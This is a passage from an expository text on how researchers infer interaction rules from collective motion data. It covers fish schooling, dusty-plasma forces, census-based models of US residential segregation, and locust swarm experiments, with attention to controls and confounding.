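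A negative control shows what the method finds when there is no interaction. Couture shifted each fish's record in time, so that the fish in a "virtual group" had swum in the same tank but not together. The test measures an interaction share by comparing the errors of two forecasts of how closely a school's headings will agree. The first forecast uses the real group's behaviour, and the second uses model fish that respond to the tank but not to each other. If the squared error is 1 for the first and 4 for the second, the share is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. In 17 recordings of two species, real schools scored between 0.54 and 0.91, and virtual groups between −0.10 and 0.07.

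That is good evidence that the method doesn't mistake the tank's effects for social behaviour. But while shuffling preserves the effects of the walls, it removes those of anything that influenced all the fish at one moment, such as a noise or a passing shadow. If real fish turn together because of a noise, they will differ from the shuffled ones even if they ignore each other. Couture shows that an unrecorded common influence and a direct interaction can produce exactly the same share.

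Couture also required the fitted model to produce a group that stays together in simulation. This is sensible, because a term that can't hold a simulated flock together is a poor candidate for explaining how real flocks stay together. No model fitted to pigeon flocks met the requirement, so Couture reports no result for pigeons.

### Error bands

To put an error band on a learned term, the researcher refits the model many times and records how much the term varies at each point. Each refit should leave out or resample whole recordings, or at least long blocks of time. Successive video frames are nearly identical, so resampling single frames makes the band far too narrow.

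Checking a map square by square can also produce false discoveries. If the map has 400 squares, each with a 95% band, about 20 will appear to differ from zero even when there is no interaction. It is better to test the average over a region chosen in advance, such as all neighbours ahead of the fish and heading left.

As with the refits of the protein model, the band leaves out any error that all the refits share.

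### A strong check: forces in a dusty plasma

*Learning force laws in many-body systems* (Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues, 2024) shows how to check a learned term in a system that is better understood than any animal group. The system is a dusty plasma, an electrically charged gas with small particles suspended in it. The team floated between 9 and 18 plastic spheres in the gas, each about a hundredth of a millimetre wide, and tracked them in three dimensions.

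The spheres become negatively charged and repel each other. Ions streaming downwards past each sphere also create a positively charged wake beneath it, which attracts other spheres. When two spheres float at different heights, the forces on them are therefore not equal and opposite. Yu and colleagues modelled the horizontal acceleration of each sphere as

acceleration = sum of forces from the other spheres + force from the surroundings − γ × velocity

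with all forces divided by the sphere's mass. Three neural networks, trained together, supplied the two kinds of force and the drag coefficient γ. The spheres differed in size, so each one needed a label. The team used its average height, because heavier spheres float lower.

In five experiments, R squared on held-out data was between 0.991 and 0.996. The team warn that such a score validates only the sum of the three parts, because one network could overestimate its part and another underestimate its part by the same amount. To make this less likely, they gave the networks as few inputs in common as possible. They then chose the mass of each sphere as a quantity they could calculate separately from two of the parts.

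The first estimate of mass came from the drag coefficient, γ. A standard formula for these spheres gives γ = 12.2P/d, where P is the gas pressure in pascals and d is the diameter in micrometres. At 1 pascal, a drag coefficient of 1.22 per second implies a diameter of 10 micrometres. The known density of the plastic then gives a mass of 0.79 nanograms.

The second estimate came from the interaction. At equal heights, the forces on two spheres should be equal and opposite, so the lighter one accelerates more. For one pair, the learned accelerations differed by a factor of 2.6, which means one sphere was 2.6 times as heavy as the other. The two estimates agreed closely across all the experiments, although the training did not require them to.

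This is much stronger evidence than the R squared, but the two estimates were not completely independent. The interaction determines only the ratios of the masses, because multiplying every mass by four and every charge by two leaves the accelerations unchanged. The team fixed the overall scale by setting the average mass of the largest type of sphere to the manufacturer's figure. Both estimates also relied on the same height label, so a poor label would have affected both.

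### Learning from a formula that fails

Yu and colleagues next fitted the textbook formula for repulsion in a plasma to the learned interaction. For spheres at equal heights, a distance ρ apart, the force is

F = (A/ρ)(1/ρ + 1/λ)e^(−ρ/λ)

The value of A depends on the two charges, and the screening length λ determines how quickly the force fades. The formula was a good approximation, but its errors had a clear pattern. The team expected this because the formula leaves out the wakes.

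The fitted constants also disagreed with theory. The screening length should depend only on the plasma, but it varied by almost a factor of three between pairs of spheres and was longer for larger spheres. In simple theory, charge grows as mass to the power 1/3, so a sphere with twice the mass has 26% more charge. The fitted power rose with gas pressure from 0.30 to 0.80, and at 0.80 a sphere with twice the mass has 74% more charge.

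These departures could be real or could be produced by the method. To check, the team simulated spheres that obeyed the simple theory, including wakes, and analysed them in the same way. The fitted power was 0.31, close to the true 1/3, and the screening length hardly varied with size. The method doesn't seem to create either departure by itself, so the team conclude that both are probably real.

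The simulation also revealed an error that refitting would have missed. The true screening length was 0.80 mm, but the fits gave 0.48 to 0.52 mm because the formula had to compensate for the effect of the wakes. The team calculated its error bars from ten models trained on different parts of the recording, and states that the bars do not account for bias. The fitted screening length is therefore useful for comparing spheres but unreliable as a measurement of the plasma.

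### What living systems allow

The first four steps need only recordings and computing time, so they are possible for fish, cells, crowds and cities. For a city, the positive control can be a simulated population that follows the economist Thomas Schelling's rule that households move when too few of their neighbours belong to their own group.

An independent measurement is harder to find, because animals have no counterpart to the equal and opposite forces that gave Yu and colleagues their second estimate of mass. The best substitute is often the self term, which researchers can measure in isolated individuals, as Brückner and colleagues did with cancer cells. Calovi, Litchinko and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling and modeling interactions in fish with burst-and-coast swimming*, recorded over 300,000 swimming bursts by single rummy-nose tetras before modelling pairs.

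A mismatch is harder to interpret in animals than in spheres, because an animal may behave differently when others are present. Calovi and colleagues used a typical random turn of 0.35 radians for single fish and 0.45 for pairs. The difference could be a real change in behaviour, or part of the interaction that the model does not capture.

Anatomy can provide another comparison. If fish respond by sight, the learned response should disappear in their blind region, which biologists can measure separately. For cities, researchers can't even make the comparison with isolated units, because nobody can observe a neighbourhood without the rest of the city.

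Researchers can study where a formula fails in any system, but random movement makes this much harder. The interaction models of golden shiners discussed earlier explained about 10% of the variation in acceleration, whereas the plasma model explained more than 99%. Noise could therefore hide a misfit in the fish data that would be obvious in the plasma data.

### How attraction can look like alignment

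Suppose a fish accelerates towards its neighbour at 0.5 cm/s² for every centimetre between them and doesn't respond to the neighbour's velocity. If Δx is the neighbour's position minus the fish's, the true rule is a = 0.5Δx.

Now suppose that the neighbours farther ahead also tend to be moving faster, as happens while a school is stretching out. Let Δv be the neighbour's velocity minus the fish's, and let Δx rise by 0.4 cm on average for every 1 cm/s of Δv. A researcher who regresses acceleration on Δv alone will find a coefficient of

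0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2

The fish seems to match its neighbour's velocity at a rate of 0.2 per second, although it has no such tendency. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. The regression adds 0.2 to the true alignment, so the bias can also hide a real effect. If the fish actively moved away from its neighbour's velocity at a rate of 0.2 per second, the regression would give an alignment of zero.

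The false alignment would pass several of the checks. It would improve predictions on held-out data, and refits would give a narrow range of values around 0.2. It would also vanish when the researcher shuffled the neighbours, because the attraction that produces it is real. Simulating fish with attraction alone would reveal the error, since the same regression would give 0.2 for them too.

Including both Δx and Δv in the regression gives the correct attraction (0.5) and alignment (0) if the measurements are accurate. If tracking errors double the variance of the part of Δx that Δv doesn't predict, the regression instead gives an attraction of 0.25 and an alignment of 0.10, which is half the false alignment it gives when Δx is left out.

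The same bias can inflate the number of neighbours that seem to matter. *Inferring the rules of interaction of shoaling fish* (Herbert-Read, Perna and colleagues, 2011) found that a mosquitofish's turns were as strongly correlated with its second and third nearest neighbours as with its nearest. In a joint fit of all three, a nearest neighbour 15 cm ahead produced five times as much acceleration as a second neighbour in the same place.

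Some ambiguities remain even with perfect data on both variables. If a fish steers for where its neighbour will be in 0.4 seconds relative to itself, its acceleration is approximately

0.5(Δx + 0.4Δv) = 0.5Δx + 0.2Δv

This equation is identical to the one for attraction plus alignment. If a fish reacts to where its neighbour was 0.4 seconds ago, the equation has a minus sign instead of the plus, and the fish will seem to turn away from the direction its neighbour is heading. In each case, the equation can be right without showing what the fish is responding to.

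### Do fish align with each other?

Many models of schooling include a rule that fish match their neighbours' headings. Two studies in 2011 cast doubt on this rule. Katz and colleagues found no evidence that golden shiners explicitly match each other's body orientation, and concluded that alignment emerges from attraction and repulsion. Herbert-Read and colleagues found only weak evidence of matching in groups of two, four and eight mosquitofish. A fish's turn depended clearly on the direction to its neighbour and much less clearly on the neighbour's heading. They suggested that fish align by following those in front, since a fish's direction best matched the direction in which a fish ahead of it had been swimming about a second earlier.

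The evidence in the mosquitofish study came from averaged maps. The fitted model confirmed the attraction and repulsion, but it could not have revealed alignment, because its inputs for each neighbour were only distance and direction, not the neighbour's heading.

Calovi and colleagues separated attraction from alignment by symmetry. Let ψ be the angle at which a fish sees its neighbour and Δφ the difference between their headings. In a mirror image of the scene both angles change sign, so the turn must change sign too. The team wrote the social part of the turn as

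F₁(d)·O₁(ψ)·E₁(Δφ) + F₂(d)·O₂(Δφ)·E₂(ψ)

where d is the distance between the fish. The O functions change sign with their angle, and the E functions don't. The first term is attraction, which is zero when the neighbour is straight ahead. The second is alignment, which is zero when the headings already agree.

Calovi and colleagues fitted the attraction and alignment terms together to about 200,000 swimming bursts by pairs of rummy-nose tetras, leaving out bursts within two body lengths of the wall. Alignment was the stronger influence when the fish were less than about 7.5 cm apart, and attraction was stronger beyond that. Alignment was strongest when the neighbour was ahead and almost vanished when it was behind. They think the mosquitofish study probably underestimated alignment because it didn't use the symmetries of these terms.

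Their result is good evidence that a tetra's turn depends on its neighbour's heading as well as its position. The joint fit avoids the simplest way a false alignment term could arise, and excluding the wall removes another cause. But a tetra that steers for its neighbour's future position would produce the same alignment term. The term's details are less certain than its existence. Escobedo and colleagues studied the same species in a bowl and found that the term changed sign when the neighbour was well behind, instead of vanishing.

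The studies examined different fish species, so their findings can all be correct. Heras and colleagues' network also showed regions of alignment in zebrafish, and *Deciphering Interactions in Moving Animal Groups* reported effects of both position and orientation in another species in 2012. The negative results from 2011 count against alignment only if the method could have detected it.

Mudaliar and Schaerf (2023), in *An examination of force maps targeted at orientation interactions in moving groups*, tested this on simulations. A force map sorts every observation by variables such as the distance and heading of a neighbour, then averages the fish's response within each bin. They made such maps, mostly for groups of ten, under three known rules:

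- In the first model, individuals only aligned.
- The second had repulsion within 1 unit, alignment from 1 to 6 and attraction from 6 to 14.
- The third had attraction and repulsion but no alignment.

Maps of turning against distance and heading difference did fairly well. They showed alignment in the first model and in groups of the second that swam in parallel, though they tended to overestimate the range of alignment and underestimate the strength of the turns. In the third model they showed faint alignment at most. When groups in the second model swarmed or circled, the maps showed no clear alignment even though the rule was the same, so a force map can miss an alignment rule that is present.

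More detailed maps, which used the neighbour's exact position as well as its heading, were less reliable and had many empty bins. Making each simulation ten times longer barely helped, because the parallel groups soon settled into a stable formation. A simpler plot, which shows only how neighbours at each position are heading, was misleading because it showed a ring of strongly aligned neighbours in the third model, which had no alignment rule.

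Mudaliar and Schaerf suggest that Herbert-Read and colleagues may not have chosen the best variables. The mosquitofish maps used the direction to a neighbour and the difference in heading, with only a coarse division by distance. In 2021, three members of the original team reported signs of alignment in the same species, based on correlations between headings over a range of time lags. Following the fish in front also produces such correlations, so this evidence is not decisive either. A better test would be to map turning against distance and heading difference using the original tracks.

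A robust pattern can still have a misleading name. In *Selective social interactions and speed-induced leadership in schooling fish*, Puy, Gimeno and colleagues (2024) mapped the acceleration of black neon tetras against their velocity relative to the nearest neighbour. The fish aligned with faster neighbours but seemed to turn away from the direction of slower ones. This "anti-alignment" persisted at different distances from the walls and from the neighbour, and in groups of different sizes.

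The team then put the measured force into a simulation. The simulation reproduced the map, but some simulated fish kept accelerating and shot to the front of the group, which real fish didn't do. In a second simulation, fish ignored slower neighbours. This also produced the apparent anti-alignment, because a fish with a slower nearest neighbour was responding to faster fish farther away. The second simulation matched the real school better than the standard model did in several other ways, such as the spread of distances between neighbours.

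Puy and colleagues confirmed the idea with a control in which they knew which fish was the follower. When they compared each fish with itself 0.2 seconds later, treating its future self as the leader, the map showed pure alignment. When they compared it with itself 0.2 seconds earlier, it appeared to anti-align everywhere, although it was only turning from its earlier heading. In the real school, time-delayed correlations showed that faster fish led and slower ones followed. A reaction delay can also produce false anti-alignment, but it would do so for both fast and slow neighbours, so it can't by itself explain the difference between them.

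There is therefore good evidence for an alignment term in rummy-nose tetras, and weak evidence against one in mosquitofish and golden shiners. In all three species, it is still unclear whether a fish matches its neighbour's heading or anticipates where the neighbour is going. Distinguishing the two would require a partner whose body can point one way while it moves another, and recordings of freely swimming fish are unlikely to provide this.

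## A social case in full: residential segregation in US census data

In *Sociohydrodynamics*, Seara, Colen and colleagues (2025) used census records of where Black and White Americans live to fit an equation for how the two populations move. They then compared its coefficients with the neighbourhood preferences people report. Their study goes through most of the steps described so far, in a system where experiments are seldom possible. The equation reproduces the broad changes of four decades fairly well, but it is much less certain that its coefficients measure people's preferences.

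### Schelling's households

The study builds on the model of segregation that Thomas Schelling published in 1971. Households of two groups live on a grid with some empty squares. A household is content if

N_similar / N_total ≥ T

where N_similar is the number of its neighbours from its own group, N_total is the number of all its neighbours and T is a threshold. In the version that *Solving Stochastic Inverse Problems in Embedding Space* (2025) uses, a discontented household moves to a random place. With eight neighbours and T = 0.3, a household is content even if five of the eight belong to the other group. Yet a threshold of about 30% is enough to segregate the whole grid, because each move changes the make-up of two neighbourhoods and can make other households discontented.

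*Emergence* (2025) concludes that segregation doesn't necessarily imply racism. A map of a segregated city can't show how strong its residents' preferences are, so Seara and colleagues studied how the map changes.

### From five censuses to two fields

The US census counts residents by tract, an area with a few thousand people. Seara and colleagues used the counts of non-Hispanic White and non-Hispanic Black residents from 1980, 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2020. They converted the counts to densities on a grid and smoothed them with a Gaussian filter, a weighted average in which a place 3 km away counts about 60% as much as the place itself. They then divided by the highest combined density anywhere in the county in any census. This gives two fields, φ_W and φ_B, and the remainder, φ₀ = 1 − φ_W − φ_B, represents vacant housing.

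Coarse-graining requires fields that vary slowly. The White density was correlated over about seven tract lengths and the Black density over about four. A tract length is the square root of a typical tract's area, for example 1.4 km in Cook County (Chicago) and 2.8 km in Fulton County (Atlanta). Segregation maps also changed little from one census to the next.

The definition of vacancy is cruder. A suburb of detached houses with a tenth of the county's highest density counts as 90% vacant, even if every house is occupied and zoning forbids building more. Homes of Hispanic and Asian residents also count as vacant, so a district where Hispanic families replaced White ones seems to have emptied. The team suggest adding Hispanic residents as a third field and letting housing capacity vary by place.

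They estimated rates of change by drawing a cubic spline through the data from the five censuses. The spline gives a rate for every year, but each place still has only four measured changes.

### Testing whether the fields predict themselves

An equation for φ_W and φ_B alone can work only if their present values largely determine how they change. To test this without choosing an equation, the team trained a convolutional neural network, a type of network designed for images, which applies the same small filters at every position. It took maps of the two fields and of h, the highest combined density each place ever reached, and output each field's rate of change.

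Seara and colleagues trained the network on 34 counties with at least a million residents each, using pairs of maps up to a year apart. They tested it on Los Angeles, Cook, Harris (Houston) and Fulton counties, for which the training data included only 1980 to 1990. Starting from the 1980 map, the network predicted one year at a time until 2020, using each prediction as the input for the next. The squared errors shown here are from their preprint and are relative to the error from assuming that nothing changed after 1980. The linear forecast continues the trend of the 1980s.

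| County | No change | Linear growth | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fulton | 1.00 | 1.58 | 0.67 |
| Cook | 1.00 | 1.97 | 0.44 |
| Harris | 1.00 | 2.20 | 0.61 |
| Los Angeles | 1.00 | 3.50 | 0.50 |

The preprint's absolute errors for Harris County imply a ratio of 1.00 for the network, apparently because of a misprint. The network also predicted better than an exponential growth model. A prediction of no change is hard to beat when populations shift slowly, so cutting its error by 33% to 56% is a respectable result.

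However, the network had information from later censuses, because the map of h was made from all five. If a place's combined density in 1980 was below h, the place must have been fuller in a later census, so h identifies the places that were going to grow. The simple forecasts didn't have this information. Retraining the network with a capacity map from 1980 alone would show how much of its advantage remains.

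The team next calculated the network's saliency, defined here as the derivative of the predicted change at one place with respect to the density at another. The saliency was concentrated within five tract lengths, or 7 to 14 km in the four test counties. The network's filters could reach at least 24 km in every direction, so its design didn't force this result. This short range justifies an equation that uses only the densities at a place and their slopes there.

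Local saliency shows that change in a neighbourhood depends on conditions nearby. It doesn't show where the new residents came from, and only 53% of US moves in 2022 stayed within one county. To check that local saliency doesn't require short moves, the team simulated a magnet as a grid of up and down spins. Any two spins could swap places, however far apart, but the chance of a swap depended only on the spins next to them. The saliency in this simulation was still local.

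### A positive control with simulated residents

The saliency between groups also has a sign. It is negative, for example, if having more Black residents in a place lowers the predicted growth of its White population. Seara and colleagues simulated Schelling-type agents along a line to test whether such signs reflect preferences. Each group's liking for a place rose or fell in proportion to the density of the other group. The groups avoided each other in one set of simulations and attracted each other in another. In two more sets, one group approached while the other retreated.

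They trained a separate network on each of the four sets. In every case, the saliency at distance zero had the same sign as the slope of the preference they had put in.

This control is useful because it shows that the method finds the right sign when preferences drive the movement. But preferences were the only reason the simulated agents had to favour one place over another. Testing whether something else could produce the same sign would also require training the same network on a simulated city whose households ignore race and sort by income.

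### The equation, term by term

For each group, the equation starts from a head count, like the one for the corridor earlier. Along a line,

∂φ/∂t = −∂J/∂x + S

where J is the flow of residents past a point and S is growth. The flow has three parts:

J = −T(φ₀·∂φ/∂x − φ·∂φ₀/∂x) + φφ₀·∂π/∂x + Γφφ₀·∂³φ/∂x³

- Diffusion, with strength T, describes people who move at random. On balance they spread from crowded places to emptier ones.
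- The term with π describes movement up a gradient of preference. π measures how attractive a place is to the group, and residents drift in the direction in which it rises. The flow needs both residents to move (φ) and vacancies to receive them (φ₀).
- Surface tension, with strength Γ, smooths out sharp boundaries between groups. Without it the equation can produce ever finer stripes of segregation, and the team added it mainly to prevent that.
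- Growth is S = rφ, a constant percentage each year, with a separate r for each group and county.

The team derived the diffusion and preference terms from a model in which agents hop between adjacent sites and are more likely to make moves that increase π. The derivation uses a mean-field approximation, which replaces each agent's actual surroundings with averages.

The preference function is quadratic:

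π = aφ_W + bφ_B + cφ_W² + dφ_Wφ_B + eφ_B²

Each group has its own five constants. If b is negative for White residents, they tend to leave places where the Black population is rising for places where it is lower. The squared and product terms let a preference change direction. With b = −1, e = 2 and φ_W held fixed, for example, the slope of π is −1 + 4φ_B, so residents avoid Black neighbours when φ_B is below 0.25 and are drawn to them when it is higher.

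To fit the equation, the team first subtracted growth. The rest is a sum of known functions of the maps, each multiplied by an unknown constant, so linear regression gives T, Γ and the five preference constants for each group. The team restricted T and Γ to positive values to keep the solutions stable, so their signs come from this constraint and not from the data.

### How well the equation fits

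Seara and colleagues then solved the equation from 1980 to 2020 in each county. It reproduced several large shifts, such as the growth of the Black population in southwestern Harris County and the decline of the White population in southeastern Los Angeles County. They report that the equation's errors in the four test counties were comparable to the network's.

The equation had an easier test than the network, though, because its constants for each county were fitted to the same four decades used to test it, while the network had trained on only the first of those decades in the test counties. Sixteen constants are too few to encode a map of more than a thousand squares, so the fit is some evidence for the equation. But the densities are correlated over roughly 10 km, so a hundred adjoining one-kilometre squares contain little more information than one.

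A harder test would be to fit the equation to data from 1980–2000 and forecast 2020, or to forecast one county using constants fitted to another. The second test might well succeed, since the preference constants were similar across the 38 counties. The equation is a promising effective law for population densities, but it has not yet been used to make a true forecast.

### Comparing the coefficients with surveys

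The fitted constants suggest that White residents move away from areas with more Black residents, and that Black residents move towards areas with more White residents. This agrees with several surveys. In Detroit in 1976 and 1992, interviewers showed people drawings of neighbourhoods with 15 homes and different numbers of Black households. The share of White respondents who said they would feel comfortable fell steadily as the number of Black households rose. Black respondents tended to rank mixed neighbourhoods highest. Later surveys in Detroit, Atlanta, Los Angeles and Boston gave similar results.

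The surveys also led the team to choose a quadratic π, so they can't serve as independent evidence for that form. They didn't determine the signs, so the comparison could have failed. But two signs would both match by chance one time in four, and the 38 counties aren't independent tests because they went through the same national changes.

The surveys and the equation also measure different things. In most of the survey questions, respondents had to imagine that they had found a nice house they could afford, which removes the effect of price and isolates their preferences. A census records where people ended up after prices, lenders and landlords had also affected the outcome.

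In the preprint, Seara and colleagues fitted a larger diffusion constant for Black residents than for White residents. They compared this with mobility figures showing that about 10% of Black residents moved between 2019 and 2020, compared with about 8% of White residents. The published paper keeps the diffusion result but not the mobility figures. Those figures were weak support for the result, because diffusion depends on the square of the distance moved as well as on the number of moves. Moving 12% farther each time would raise a group's diffusion constant as much as moving 25% more often. Some moves are also evictions, and the preprint cites a study of forced displacement from rented housing alongside the mobility figures.

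In one result that disagreed with the surveys, the squared and product terms for White residents indicated a preference for neighbourhoods with few White and many Black residents. The team suggest that this may reflect gentrification, in which wealthier people move into poorer areas, and propose testing the idea with data on income or housing costs. Their explanation is plausible, but if incomes and housing costs can produce this part of the fitted "preference", they could also have produced the parts that match the surveys.

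### The same signs without racial preferences

Suppose that nobody in a county cares about race, and that both groups simply want good schools. Suppose also that, because of past differences in funding, school quality follows

q = 0.5φ_W − 0.5φ_B

Both groups then move up the gradient of q, so π = q for everyone. The regression gives b = −0.5 for White residents and a = 0.5 for Black residents. These values make it look as if White residents avoid Black residents and Black residents seek out White ones, although both groups want the same thing. Refits and held-out data would confirm the values. The two groups' preference functions are identical in this simple version, but unequal incomes alone would make them differ.

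The distinction matters for policy because equalising school funding would change where people move under one explanation but not the other. To tell the two explanations apart from records alone, researchers would have to add school quality to the regression, which would work only if school quality sometimes varied independently of who lives nearby.

Seara and colleagues acknowledge, citing Schelling himself, that a model built only on preferences about neighbours leaves out discrimination and economic inequality. Barriers such as redlining, the refusal of mortgages in certain districts, make some areas harder for one group to enter, whatever its members prefer. The preprint proposes adding a constant to π for each location, which could represent a fixed advantage, such as a coastline, but not school quality that changes along with the population. The published paper calls segregation "a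 multifactorial phenomenon" and says that the model neglects many influences on where people live.

Other models produce segregation with weaker assumptions about motives. In *Relocation without preference* (2026), movers have no preference between destinations, yet the city can freeze into a segregated state. Van Dissel, Pham and Merbis (2026), in *Symmetric preferences, asymmetric outcomes*, specify only the rates at which people move into and out of homes, depending on who lives next door. They argue that preferences are hard to infer, whereas administrative records often give the rates. If White households fill vacancies beside other White households at a high rate, the cause could be the buyers' preferences or an estate agent's choice of whom to show the house.

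### Evidence that separates the causes

Economists have looked for variation in a neighbourhood's racial composition that is unrelated to its other attractions. *Preferences over the Racial Composition of Neighborhoods* (Davis, Gregory and Hartley, 2025) uses terrain to find it. Across the United States, different kinds of household tend to live on different terrain, such as plains or hills. Two neighbourhoods with the same terrain should therefore differ in composition if one is in a metropolitan area with more Black residents overall. Davis and colleagues used only this predicted difference to estimate preferences, and controlled for any preference for the terrain itself.

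They applied the method to 197 metropolitan areas, using the addresses in a large sample of credit records from 1999 to 2019. Many but not all kinds of household had strong preferences for neighbourhoods made up mostly or entirely of their own race. The records don't include race, so the team estimated it from the census block where each household first appeared. They show that errors in these estimates would make such preferences look weaker than they are. The method assumes that a metropolitan area's overall make-up is unrelated to the unmeasured attractions of particular neighbourhoods.

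This is much better evidence for racial preferences than the signs in the census equation, because the comparison was designed to exclude schools and other amenities. It supports the claim that White residents avoid areas with more Black residents more clearly than the claim that Black residents seek out White areas, since Black households that want neighbours of their own race would not do so.

Preferences are not the only cause. Davis and colleagues cite research showing that Black households also face barriers to entry, as well as steering, in which estate agents direct buyers to different areas according to race. They also cite a study that found that preferences, not wealth, explain why Black and White households live in neighbourhoods of different economic status. So income may matter less than the school example suggests, but discrimination would still affect the fitted π.

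### Hysteresis and neighbourhood tipping

Seara and colleagues also used a simplified equation to study how segregation might respond to changing preferences. They made π linear and gave both groups the same preference for their own members. They also gave the groups the same attitude toward each other, and slowly changed it from attraction (a coefficient of 1) to avoidance (−0.6) and back.

As attraction weakened, the groups stayed mixed for a while and then separated abruptly. When attraction strengthened again, they stayed separate well past the point where they had split. This lag, called hysteresis, also occurs in magnets. Over part of the range of attraction, one town can therefore be integrated and another segregated even if their residents have identical preferences, because the towns have different histories. The simulated residents have no memory, so history affects them only through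 where people already live.

The team suggest that this may help explain neighbourhood tipping, in which a small change in a neighbourhood's population sets off a rapid shift. In the model, a town near the edge of the range where two states are possible can switch from one to the other after a small disturbance.

The simulation is only loosely connected to the census fit. The fitted coefficients between the groups have opposite signs, while the simulation set them equal. When coefficients of opposite sign are large enough, the simplified model can produce different behavior, in which one group endlessly follows the other across the map. The preprint also shows that hysteresis disappears when one group's preference has a large enough squared term, and the census fit includes squared terms. Running the same simulation with the fitted preference functions would be a much more relevant test.

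Tipping can also occur without this kind of lag. In the model of van Dissel and colleagues, both groups follow identical rules, but one group takes over once the tendency to join one's own group passes a critical strength. This transition is continuous, so the system would normally follow the same path when the tendency is slowly raised as when it is slowly lowered. A record of a neighbourhood that tipped therefore can't confirm hysteresis. Their results also show that a mean-field approximation can be far off. For one set of rates, it gives a critical strength of about 1.9, while simulations give about 3.8. The census equation relies on the same kind of approximation, so any tipping point calculated from it should be treated as very rough.

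### Forecasts that make no claim about preferences

Kinkhabwala, Barron and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting racial dynamics at the neighborhood scale using Density-functional Fluctuation Theory*, forecast the same kind of census data without assuming why people move. They start from how neighbourhoods differ at one moment. If a county is half White and people live in random places, nearly all neighbourhoods of 1,000 people will be between 47% and 53% White. Real neighbourhoods are much more spread out. The theory describes the difference with a penalty function for the White share n:

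H(n) = vn + f(n)

The constant v adjusts for the county's overall composition. The function f, which is the same for all counties, describes how strongly neighbourhoods tend towards one group or the other.

The forecast then moves each neighbourhood towards more probable compositions in small random steps. At each step, the White share, n, falls with probability n/(1 + e^(−H′)) and rises with probability (1 − n)/(1 + e^(H′)), where H′ is the slope of H. In a neighbourhood that is 70% White, if H′ = 0, the probabilities are 0.35 for a fall and 0.15 for a rise, so the neighbourhood drifts back towards half and half. If H′ = −0.5, they are 0.26 and 0.19, and the drift is much slower.

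The team used data from the 1990s to set the speed of change, then forecast how neighbourhoods in Los Angeles, Cook and Harris counties would change from 2000 to 2010. They supplied the actual change in each county's overall composition, which in a real forecast would come from a demographic projection. The theory predicted that mixed neighbourhoods would change most unpredictably and would, on average, lose the largest share of White residents. The 2010 census showed both trends.

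Chen, Kinkhabwala and colleagues (2020) tested the theory on a simulated city in *Forecasting the dynamics of segregated population distributions at the neighborhood scale*. They placed 1,000 red and 1,000 blue Schelling-type agents on a grid and suddenly turned 350 red agents blue. From earlier counts in each of 25 blocks, the theory accurately forecast how the agents would rearrange themselves, without any information about their preferences. The team say that the functions capture the combined effect of everything that drives segregation, including housing policy and economic status, and this is also the safest reading of π in the census equation.

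Ellis, Wright and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting neighborhood racial change in large US metropolitan areas, 1990–2010*, use an even simpler method. They sort neighbourhoods into types by racial composition and tabulate how often each type turns into each of the others.

The published results don't show which method forecasts best. Kinkhabwala and colleagues predicted shares over ten years in areas of 500 to 2,500 people, while Seara and colleagues predicted densities over forty years on maps smoothed over several kilometres. A fair comparison would give each method the censuses up to 2000 and the same county totals, then test its predictions for the same neighbourhoods in 2020. If the census equation predicted best, planners would have a reason to use it, but its accuracy wouldn't show why residents moved, because the result could be the same if they cared only about schools.

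## What an intervention shows that a fit cannot

Experimenters can manipulate groups of marching locusts to find out what the insects respond to, in ways that are impossible with the residents of a county. In such experiments, the accepted explanation of a well-known data set failed, even though it had fitted the data well.

### Density and order in the same data

Desert locust swarms begin with bands of young locusts that can't yet fly and march across the ground together. The Vicsek model explains their coordination simply: each individual takes on the average direction of the neighbours within a fixed radius, plus a random error. The errors dominate when individuals have few neighbours and cancel when they have many, so the group should change from disordered movement to moving in the same direction above a critical density.

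Buhl, Sumpter and colleagues (2006), in *From Disorder to Order in Marching Locusts*, put between 5 and 120 young locusts in a ring-shaped arena and tracked them for eight hours. Below about 17 moving locusts per square metre, the insects seldom marched together. Between about 25 and 62, they marched together for long periods but sometimes all reversed direction. Above 74, they kept going the same way for hours. The New York Times (2007) gave the explanation accepted at the time, which was that every locust tries to align with any neighbour, but this has little effect until there are enough neighbours.

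Buhl and colleagues controlled density by choosing how many locusts to put in the arena. They could not control order, meaning how closely the locusts' directions agreed, because it came from the locusts' responses to one another. A locust in a crowded arena therefore saw more neighbours and also better-aligned ones. If locusts join in whenever their neighbours agree, however few there are, a model based on density would still fit almost as well as the true rule, because agreement rose with density. Putting both variables in a regression would help little, because it is hard to separate the effects of variables that rise and fall together, as it was with the hares and lynx.

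### Setting order and density separately

Sayin, Couzin-Fuchs and colleagues (2025), in *The behavioral mechanisms governing collective motion in swarming locusts*, first studied wild bands in Kenya during the 2020 outbreak. They disabled one sense in each of several groups of locusts, marked the insects and put them back. The 89 locusts with clipped antennae marched with the band, as did the 54 that could no longer detect polarised light and the 110 controls. The 114 blinded locusts kept walking, but in random directions. Even in dense bands, where other locusts constantly bumped into them, contact often did not guide them.

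The team then tested locusts in virtual reality. A real locust walked freely on a device that kept it in place, surrounded by a projected band of 64 virtual locusts. The experimenters varied the band's density from 1 to 64 per square metre and, independently, its order from 0 (random directions) to 1 (all in the same direction). In 421 trials, the real locust's alignment with the band rose strongly with order and did not depend significantly on density.

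A locust that averaged its neighbours' directions would have behaved differently. If it averaged over all the locusts within the nearest square metre, and the order was 0.5, the average would typically miss the band's true direction by about 38° with 4 neighbours but only about 9° with 64. Density should therefore have mattered a great deal at intermediate order. At perfect order it shouldn't matter even in the Vicsek model, because all the neighbours face the same way and the average is the same however many there are.

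Sayin and colleagues say their densities exceeded the range in the 2006 study by Buhl and colleagues, which they give as 2 to 62 moving locusts per square metre. But Buhl and colleagues described groups above 74 per square metre, so the virtual bands did not reach the densities at which marching was steadiest.

The team also reanalysed the 2006 data and found that, once they allowed for the statistical effects of group size, order was independent of density there too. Group size can change how ordered a group appears even when individuals behave identically. For example, a study might call a group ordered when at least 65% of its members are going the same way. If each locust on the ring independently walks in the prevailing direction 75% of the time, a group of five would be ordered about 65% of the time and a group of fifty about 94%. Other measures make small groups look more ordered,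 since three locusts walking at random will all agree a quarter of the time and thirty almost never will.

This reanalysis is the part of the case that most needs an independent check, because the article covers it in one sentence and a supplementary figure. Iain Couzin, an author of both studies, accepts the reanalysis. "Things we thought we saw weren't there," he told Wright (2025) in *Desert Locusts Follow Unexpected Motion Rules*.

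### One locust between two bands

The density result alone doesn't rule out alignment, because a locust that matched the direction of its five nearest neighbours, however far away, would ignore density too. Sayin and colleagues therefore placed a locust midway between two virtual bands that marched side by side in the same direction.

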